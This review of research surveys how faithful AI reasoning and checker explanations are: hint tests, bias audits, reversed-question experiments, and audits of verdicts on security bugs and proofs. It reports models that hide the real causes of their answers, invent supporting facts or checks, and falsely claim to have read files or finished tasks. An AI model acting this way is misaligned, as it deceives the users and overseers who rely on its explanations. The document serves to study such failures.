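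Before the model had written any reasoning, probes could distinguish the runs that would become motivated from the others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In a narrower test that left out the resistant runs, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read all of the reasoning. Probes that read the activations after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though a stronger model might have matched them.

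When the probes predict that a model will follow a hint, they may partly be detecting its uncertainty about the question, because an uncertain model is more likely to follow a hint. They would then give a useful warning even if the answer was only determined during the reasoning. Separating uncertainty from an answer already chosen would require comparing questions on which the model was equally uncertain without the hint.

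In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, a probe could tell which option an expert had suggested in the hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but not much better than chance in the middle. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The dip may also come from reading one token at a time, the approach that failed for Boppana and colleagues in long reasoning, since the information could have been present in other tokens.

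The point at which a model forms its answer also depends on the task. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite arithmetic experiments by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models sometimes build up an answer gradually as they reason, instead of defending one they had already chosen.

### From answering questions to checking work

Most of these experiments asked models to answer questions, not to check someone else's work. Cox and colleagues' tasks come closest to checking, because the model had to give a verdict on a statement, and the logical tasks also supplied premises to check it against. But those statements were a sentence or two long. A proof may run to many pages, and a checker has to say whether it fails and where.

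With longer material, a verdict that is readable before the rationale becomes harder to interpret. A checker may lean towards "invalid" at that point because it noticed a real gap on page three, because the proof looks amateurish, or because an earlier reviewer rejected it. A probe would give the same reading in each case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the proof and the cue separately, and then check whether the flaws in the rationale exist. None of these studies did this for a proof, a program or a news article. (Researchers can also force a wrong verdict on a fact-checking model through its prompt, which avoids steering altogether.)

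Limited access is another obstacle, because outside researchers can probe only models whose weights are public, and many checkers run on commercial models that they can only prompt. To study those models, they have to change what the checker is told and see whether its verdict and reasons change.

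## Experiments that plant a bias and read the explanation

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test whether its explanations leave something out. The researcher asks a question twice, once plainly and once with a biasing cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. The usual measure is

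acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all switched answers.

A low rate is evidence of omission, where the explanation leaves out the real cause of the answer. Omission differs from invention, where the explanation contains fabricated support. In the bridge example, the checker that followed the editor's note but quoted the article accurately had omitted the cause and invented nothing.

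Researchers do not always distinguish explanations that fail to reflect how a model reached its answer from explanations that contain false evidence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classes the early experiments of this kind as evidence of fabrication because the models' explanations failed in the first way. Most of these experiments did not measure fabrication in the narrower sense of false evidence.

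### The first tests and what changed

Turpin and colleagues (2023) hid a pattern in the prompt. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern, which is evidence of omission. An argument for a wrong answer must contain an error, but the error may be a bad inference rather than a false fact.

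Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They either cut it short after each sentence or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, then asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning omits or invents anything. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

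Later researchers questioned what an unchanged answer shows. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so few of its answers were likely to change. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) also asks whether their results would hold outside the one family of models they used. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful explanations were more common when a model's initial leaning was weak, while reasoning that left the answer unchanged was more common when the leaning was strong. A truncation test may therefore miss many unfaithful explanations that a planted cue would expose.

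How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the type of model. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied models on analytical and commonsense problems. Distilled models, which learn to reason from another model's output, relied heavily on their written reasoning, whereas other reasoning models often used it to justify an answer they had already reached.

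### Hints that reasoning models use but do not mention

Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that explanations that did not mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a thorough-looking explanation was not a sign of honesty. Young also recounts that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

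Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The hints all pointed to a wrong option and included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same option before, and an answer supposedly stolen from the answer key. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did little to predict it.

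DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. An acknowledgement rate therefore describes a model under one set of hints and one scoring rule.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change the measured rate of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, Young's main judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, and a second method found it in 97.3%. The judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the second method began with a keyword search that accepted any mention of the professor's view.

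The result also depends on whether the researcher reads a reasoning model's long working or the shorter answer it gives the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their workings but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its workings and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis of 10,506 cases, found that 11.8% had no acknowledgement in either text. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the influence. This is a problem for users of AI checkers, who usually receive only the answer.

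Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the newest models to date, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue was the user's political or ethical preference. It appeared in either the user's message or material that a software tool had returned, and its form was either a plain summary or raw emails, chat messages or browsing history.

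All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a tool than when it came in a message. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference. An AI checker often works under these conditions, since it may find an editor's opinion in an email while searching a folder.

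Each question had two sides, and on average the answers took the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Some answers may therefore have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the model had nothing to disclose. But coincidence does not easily explain why disclosure depended on where the cue appeared, since the cue's wording was the same in both places.

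All the figures in these hint experiments measure how often a model's explanation omits the hint. No comparable published test appears to cover the latest closed models, partly because outsiders cannot read their full reasoning.

### Unmentioned biases in hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that researchers had not chosen in advance. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. Another language model read a sample of the applications, suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions, and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of these characteristics. The researchers reported an unmentioned bias if the characteristic shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the deciding model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision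 flipped.

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or similar cues, usually without saying so. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

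Every figure in the two loan decisions was accurate, including the debt figure. The explanations are therefore closer to what *From Hallucination to Scheming* calls pragmatic distortion than to invention. Pragmatic distortion means stressing the considerations on one side of an argument and playing down the others.

A decision can be unfair even when the model mentions the characteristic that biased it. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases partly because it discussed applicants' demographics openly. Sometimes it brought up an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the researchers counted that as a mention. Their method can also miss biases, as it detected 85% of the cases in which they secretly instructed a model to be biased.

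### Answering yes to both questions

Experiments with reversed questions provide better evidence of invention. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger, later or farther south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. Exactly one of the answers should be yes. The researchers planted no hint. They varied the order of the names, which should not affect which one the model judges to be bigger, later or farther south.

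They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about fairly obscure books, films, people and places, and collected ten answers to each question from every model. They flagged a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which book is shorter.
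- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

They then used a language model to sort the flagged pairs by how the reasoning went wrong. One category was shifting facts, where the model changed or selectively reported facts to suit the same answer. These are the results for 11 of the models and settings:

| Model | Pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs with shifting facts |
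|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended thinking | 0.04% | 100% |

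The figures of 100% come from 18 pairs or fewer. For GPT-4o-mini, the two percentages together imply that facts shifted in about 7% of all pairs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models generally did better. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had four times the rate of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one flagged pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, The Great Hunt and House of Leaves. It usually gave The Great Hunt more than 800 pages when asked whether that book was longer, but it gave the same book about 600 when asked whether House of Leaves was longer. It put House of Leaves at around 700 both times, so the answer could be yes to both questions. When comparing the locations of two Californian ZIP codes, the model sometimes stated that ZIP codes rise from west to east, and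 sometimes, when the question was reversed, that they rise from east to west.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did something similar with two Indian films. It correctly dated Taal to 1999, but it placed Puratchikkaaran before 1999 for one question and after 1999 when the researchers reversed the question. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 out of 25 to the other. It acknowledged uncertainty in 32% of its workings but in none of its final answers. When the researchers turned extended thinking off and asked directly for the date of Puratchikkaaran, it replied that it had no specific information.

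Invented facts can also support a correct verdict. One question asked GPT-4o whether a Chinese woman called Zhao E died before an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. When the question named her first, GPT-4o always placed her in the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220, and answered correctly. When it named the cardinal first, six of ten answers described her as a 12th-century poet. Only three of the ten verdicts were wrong, because some of the answers that made her a poet still had her die before the cardinal, in one case in 1131.

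Some contradictions involved no false facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the latitudes of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina when the comparison led to "no", but when it would have led to "yes", its explanation was often that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

### Did the answer come before the facts?

Arcuschin and colleagues call this behaviour implicit post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge that the order of the names may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that the answer may then follow from those facts. In that case the page count would be wrong, but the model would have relied on it, so the model's explanation would be faithful.

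They give two main reasons to doubt that recall explains everything. In a typical model with at least 30 flagged pairs, the argument changed without a shift in facts in 18% of those pairs. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes could also partly predict the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. However, recall best explains the pairs in which the facts shifted and the argument did not, which make up about half of those flagged. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models state false support, but weaker evidence that an early answer caused them to do so.

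Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. A reviewer judged that about 2% of the pairs that passed the researchers' filters were ambiguous, which is more than the share of pairs flagged for several models. Ambiguity could therefore largely explain the lowest rates, but it cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. An earlier version of the filters produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

Pressure to give a verdict may also contribute. With a small budget for extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, it did so on only 6.5%, and the share of flagged pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. The researchers found that on some questions the model ended its longer reasoning by making up grounds for a yes or no. But letting models answer "N/A" helped only a little in most cases. GPT-4o-mini's rate, for example, fell from 13.49% to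 12.81%.

The same researchers also found an invented check in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution to a competition math problem, which asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. The model tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n above 1. The answer was right, but the working contained no such examination. When the researchers later showed the model this step in a new conversation, it agreed that the deduction was invalid.

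### Asking a model why it did something

A model may also invent an account of its own motives. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning as though the model had written it. One sentence ruled out Einstein because the model hated humans, and a milder one ruled him out because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The insertions reduced the share of lists containing the expected item from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the sentence.

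The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models gave the hostile reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, and the milder one in 14.2% to 70.9%. They often offered respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. In those cases the models not only omitted the real reason, which is what the percentages measure, but also invented a motive.

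Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every insertion, even when the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of cases after the milder sentence, so its overall disclosure rate of 35.3% probably understates the rate for cases where it followed the sentence. A model may also be more likely to disown a sentence that it did not write and that conflicts with its training.

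### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short account must omit most of them. An explanation that omits the professor's opinion may still describe other steps that led to the answer.

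To test this, they measured how much of a hint's effect passed through reasoning that did not mention it. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint and cₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

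indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the rate to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning written with it raises the rate from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. In the real experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant in all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning did affect the answers.

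This is a good reply to anyone who infers that an explanation had no effect on the answer because it leaves out the hint. But reasoning can affect the answer and still be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, worked backwards from a user's suggested answer and wrote that a cosine was 0.8, and this invented value led to that answer. A large indirect effect therefore wouldn't show whether the evidence was real or invented.

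Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. After 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two other small models. They interpret the increase over repeated attempts as a sign that the model could have mentioned the hint but usually left it out for brevity. However, a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone who reads a single explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The judge that looked for mentions found only 31% of those that a human had found, although their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held up when they excluded every explanation that contained words from the hint.

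Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and that a rationale can omit a hint without containing false steps. But they argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous when people rely on the explanation. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it, for example by reading the reasoning to diagnose a model's errors.

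## Audits of the reasons behind correct verdicts, and reports from systems in use

Experiments with planted hints mostly reveal causes that an explanation leaves out. Checking whether the stated evidence exists requires comparing it with the material. Several research groups have done this for AI checkers, including for correct verdicts, which an accuracy score would count as successes.

### Explanations of security bugs

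Hu and colleagues took 64 pairs of functions from SVEN, a public collection of security bugs. Each pair consisted of a function with a use-after-free bug and the same function after its developers had fixed it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 26B and Sonnet 5 judged every function and explained their verdicts in prose. Two security experts then reviewed each answer.

The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In 33% to 58% of pairs, the models called both versions vulnerable, which produces one correct verdict per pair whatever the reasons. They also rarely identified the bug. GPT-5.5 was right 60% of the time and raised a false alarm on 49% of the repaired functions, which implies that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. But it named the right type of bug in only 16% of all the vulnerable functions, so in roughly three-quarters of its correct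 alarms it gave another diagnosis or none.

A wrong diagnosis may come from a misreading rather than an invention. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts had "fabricated or unverifiable claims", but none of the published counts matches that figure. The experts recorded false and unverifiable claims separately, and for all answers, not only those with correct verdicts.

The false claims concerned outside facts, such as an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 cited outside facts in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models cited almost none. Unverifiable claims were spread more evenly across the models. They appeared in 19% of GPT-5.5's answers and 34% of Sonnet 5's, and the other two models fell in between.

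A rough calculation for Sonnet 5 alone gives a figure close to 60%. If each answer that cited outside facts made one such claim, about 27% of its answers contained a false one (0.44 × 0.61 ≈ 0.27), and adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives 61%. This sum assumes that no answer had both problems, and it includes answers with both right and wrong verdicts. It leaves out the other three models, so it does not support 60% as a general rate.

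An unverifiable claim may also be true. Sonnet 5 called the function disk_seqf_stop safe on the grounds that the operating system's kernel, by convention, always passes it a valid argument. The model had seen only an excerpt of the code, which could not confirm this. An engineer with the whole program could check the claim, and until then it is unsupported but not shown to be fabricated.

### A record that a program can check

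Such errors are hard to spot in prose. In the cache example from the same paper, an out-of-date comment led the model to place a real bug too early in the code. The comment also misled an LLM judge that was given the explanation.

Hu and colleagues therefore built VERA, a system that has the model fill in a structured reasoning record. The record treats each piece of memory as unallocated, allocated or freed, and a use-after-free is any access to memory in the freed state. The record has four parts:

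1. the relevant variables and operations
2. the possible paths through the code, with every operation and change of state along them
3. a finding for each type of bug
4. the verdict

For the cache example, part 1 lists cache_remove as an operation that frees the entry, and omits the real release and the later read. In part 2, the entry changes from allocated to freed at cache_remove, and the next step reads from it. Parts 3 and 4 report a use-after-free and conclude that the program is vulnerable. The verdict is right and follows from the record, but the error is now in a fixed place, and a checking program can look up cache_remove and establish that nothing in it frees memory.

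VERA applies eight checks to each record. Most use fixed rules, but two depend mainly on a language model. To test the checks, the researchers planted 13 kinds of error in records that Sonnet 5 had written. They then ran the six more reliable checks on unaltered records from six models, using 851 pairs of functions with five types of bug.

| Check | What a record needs to pass | Method | Planted errors found | Failures when the verdict was right | Failures when the verdict was wrong |
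|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | It lists the variables and operations that are in the code | Rules | 53–68% | 51% | 48% |
| Assumptions | Its claims rest on the code provided | Language model | 20–100% | Not run | Not run |
| Paths | Every step lies on a path that it has declared | Rules | 100% | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | Its evidence is not in code that can never run | Rules | 44–91% | 0% | 0% |
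| Coverage | It skips no operation on a variable that it follows | Rules | 59–71% | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | Each change of state is correct and in the right order | Rules | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| Aliases | Two names for the same memory change state together | Language model | 17–100% | Not run | Not run |
| Verdict | The verdict agrees with the rest of the record | Mostly rules | 100% | 64% | 59% |

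These failure rates include omissions as well as inventions, because a record fails the scope check if it omits a real variable or lists an imaginary one. The assumptions check comes closest to measuring fabricated support, since it looks for claims such as "cache_remove frees the entry". The researchers left it out of the large run because it had not performed well enough on the planted errors. GPT-4.1 found 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions, depending on the type of bug, while a Mistral model found at least 90%.

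The paper also reports that an ordinary LLM judge missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA found. No human had labelled these errors, so the figure depends on VERA's flags being correct. The judge also read prose explanations, while VERA read structured records. The 87% therefore measures how often the judge failed to flag what VERA flagged, and the share of real errors it missed could be higher or lower.

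An LLM auditor can also report errors that don't exist. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 carried out all eight checks itself on a record with no planted error, for the Linux function SMB2_read. It reported that the record contained a "hallucinated" change of state at steps 12 and 15, but neither the record nor the code contained that change. In another exercise, three judge models listed every error they could find in the same 3,000 records. One listed almost 21,000, about twice as many as either of the others. An error rate from a single LLM auditor may therefore depend as much on the auditor as on the explanations.

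### Did the flawed reasons come after the verdict?

The records behind correct verdicts failed VERA's checks about as often as the records behind wrong ones. One would expect this if the models chose their verdicts first and wrote the records afterwards, because the quality of a record would then not affect the verdict.

But the same result would appear if many of the correct verdicts were lucky. For bugs in which a program never releases a resource, the models flagged 75% of the functions with such a bug and 73% of those without one, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Their right and wrong verdicts on these functions probably came from the same faulty analysis, so there is no reason for the records behind them to differ. A similar result could appear if a model analysed the code properly but recorded its analysis badly.

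All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and VERA found a reasoning error in 98% of these cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised a suspicious pattern in the code, settled on "vulnerable" and then made up a sequence of events to justify it. However, the 98% does little to support this, because a wrong verdict on code that the model can see almost has to involve a reasoning error. The figure would be just as high if the error had come first and led to the verdict.

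The evidence from the pairs of functions has the same weakness. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and repaired versions failed exactly the same checks. A fixed bias towards "vulnerable" could cause this, but so could misreading the code. A repair often changes only a few lines, so a model that misread the unchanged lines would make the same mistake twice. In the cache example, the model may well have misread cache_remove as freeing the memory and reached its verdict for that reason. Its explanation, though wrong about the code, would then accurately describe how it reached the verdict.

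This kind of audit compares a finished explanation with the code, so it can show that a step is false but not when the model settled on its verdict. VERA's record puts the verdict last, but the researchers did not compare it with a record that puts the verdict first.

The clearest fabrications occurred where the models saw only part of the program. To confirm that a program never releases a resource, a checker has to follow every path out of the function, and some paths continue beyond the excerpt. In one record, the model cited an operation, nullify(image), that did not appear in the source. The state-changes check failed 58.2% of records for these resource leaks, compared with 38.6% for null pointer dereferences, another common type of bug. Missing code may therefore encourage fabrication, though the two types of bug also differ in other ways. A more direct test would give a model the same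 function with and without the surrounding code.

### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

Proofs allow a more precise audit, because an expert can mark the step where the argument fails. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral-exam problems. Experts recorded the first error in each proof that breaks the whole argument, and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix.

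One of the proofs tries to show that, among all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that only a circle could be the minimum, then concludes that the circle is the minimum without establishing that a minimum exists, which is a fatal error. An earlier step also mixes up two sign conventions, but that mistake would not invalidate the proof on its own.

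A checker that rejects this proof only because of the signs reaches the right verdict and cites a real fault, but that fault does not justify the rejection. Another checker might reject the proof because of a division by zero that it does not contain, in which case the verdict is also right but the support is fabricated. VerifierBench would probably give both the same low mark.

The marks come from another model, gpt-oss-120b, which compares a checker's reasons with the experts' notes. For an invalid proof with a fatal error, the scale works roughly as follows:

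- 1 if the checker found all the relevant errors and added no significant false ones
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed smaller ones or added a few minor false ones
- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error or relied heavily on false ones
- 0 if it accepted the proof

In a comparison with human experts, this marking agreed with theirs 96.7% of the time.

With its reasoning effort at the highest setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. Its score on those proofs fell to 55.1 when its reasons also counted. Under this marking scheme, 55.1 appears to be an average mark, not a percentage of proofs, so it doesn't follow that about a quarter of the model's correct rejections had bad reasons.

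On that reading, the average correct rejection earned m = 55.1 / 73.3 ≈ 0.75. The model could have earned exactly 0.75 every time, which would mean that it always found the fatal error. It could also have earned 1 for half of its correct rejections and 0.5 for the rest. The share with a mark of 0.5 can be anything up to 2(1 − m), which is about half. The same calculation for three other models gives:

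| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, with reasons | Average mark per correct rejection | Most that could have earned only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 | 15% |

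Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons usually matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many invalid proofs, but its reasons were less accurate. Opus 4.8 may have objected only to the most obvious errors, which are also the easiest to describe. Its reports might be more useful for getting a proof repaired, but GPT-5.5 would probably be the better choice for keeping bad proofs out of a journal.

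Kong and colleagues also examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or an unimportant choice of notation as a serious error. So it usually exaggerated something that was in the proof, which is a milder fault than inventing an error and easier for the proof's author to recognise.

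The experts' notes may not be fully independent of AI checkers. The annotators saw several model-written assessments alongside each proof, though they were told not to trust them by default. Langenburg and colleagues found that an earlier opinion influenced even experienced fingerprint specialists, so these assessments may have drawn the experts' attention to the errors that models tend to detect. If so, the marks are somewhat too high.

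### Reasons that do not match the score

LLM judges often have to compare two answers rather than look for a flaw in one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, all now old models, on pairs of answers that differed by a planted error. When a judge chose the better answer, another model checked whether its rationale identified the relevant difference or merely restated the choice.

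On a set of hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting rationale ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This ranking means little because the estimates are so uncertain. Gemini's 95% interval runs from 11% to 78%, and the published percentages appear to be based on between 4 and 13 verdicts per judge. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory.

A human reader also graded 120 of the rationales and agreed with the grading model on 91.7% of them. In every disagreement, the model had rejected a rationale that the human accepted, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. But the human could see the model's labels while grading, and might have agreed less often without them.

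A judge can also credit an answer with support that its author never gave. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to a logic puzzle that inferred "controlled" directly from "operational" and "has dispensers", without citing the puzzle's rule connecting them. A theorem prover, which accepts a step only if it follows from the cited premises, rejected this step, but the LLM judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judges filled in the missing rule themselves.

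The missing rule was true, and many human readers would also have let the step pass. Filling such a gap matters more when the task is to check whether an argument is complete, because the judge then approves an argument it partly supplied. Wu and colleagues present this as a worked example and do not say how often it happens. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which an LLM judge rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. Overall, LLM judges with access to reference solutions agreed with human reviewers, who were co-authors of the paper, on 77% to 87% of steps, compared with nearly 99% for a method that translated each step for the theorem prover.

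The models that wrote the solutions were working toward a known conclusion, much like a checker whose verdict is already settled. Their most common errors were invalid inferences and insufficient premises. Wu and colleagues believe that when the models could not validly derive the conclusion, they tended to make up an intermediate result. Counts of error types cannot confirm this, because an ordinary mistake in logic would fall into the same categories.

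Sometimes a judge states accurate reasons but gives a verdict that doesn't reflect them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named the main error in a student's solution and still gave it too high a score. The paper attributes this to how the judge turned errors into marks, not to a failure to detect them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges noted that an answer to a Thai bar exam question did not cite the decisive section of the law, but they rated its reasoning acceptable and gave it 5.5 or 6. One human examiner gave it 1 because of the omission, while two others gave it 7 and 8, so it is not clear that the judges were wrong.

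*QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges graded university-level proofs too leniently. They were reluctant to give a zero to any coherent mathematics, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. They also rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and penalised solvers who pointed out that the problem rested on a false premise. In these cases the judges accepted the solver's inventions, but did not necessarily invent anything themselves.

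Legal work provides a clearer example of fabricated support. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on an exam for members of Poland's public procurement appeals body and found that a key weakness of their output was citing irrelevant or non-existent provisions. A reader can check such a citation in minutes, while an expert might need an hour to check an invented step in a proof.

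### Invented checks in deployed models

Users of commercial systems rarely have expert notes or a log to compare with a model's claims. A simple test is to remove the material and see whether the model still describes it. When OpenAI did this with images, its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures are second-hand, from Hetzscholdt, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay credited to the AI model Claude.

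Any description of a missing image is invented, so this test does not require telling misreadings from fabrications. It does not show that the model's answer came before the description. The question's wording may suggest an answer, but the model could also invent a plausible image and then answer from that.

Ordinary users can run into the same problem by accident. An upload may fail, a scanned document may contain no readable text, or the system may cut off part of a long file. The model may then write its analysis from the file name, the request and its general knowledge of such documents. A person who asks a model to check a contract could get a list of faults, or be told there are none, even though the model never received the contract. The model often gets no signal that the file is missing, so the surrounding software may be partly responsible for the false claim to have read it.

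Hetzscholdt's essay also cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, so the lower figure for GPT-5 does not mean that newer models have stopped claiming work they have not done. The tasks are too different for the two figures to show a trend. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues are better evidence about checking, because a log recorded which files each agent had opened.

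When a model falsely claims to have finished a task, it is often hard to tell whether the model is mistaken or deceptive. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They say that models sometimes claim to have finished tasks they cannot do, and that a reasoning model's chain of thought frequently reveals an intention to deceive. A stated intention to deceive is stronger evidence of deception than a false answer alone, but the experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought can also leave out what influenced the model.

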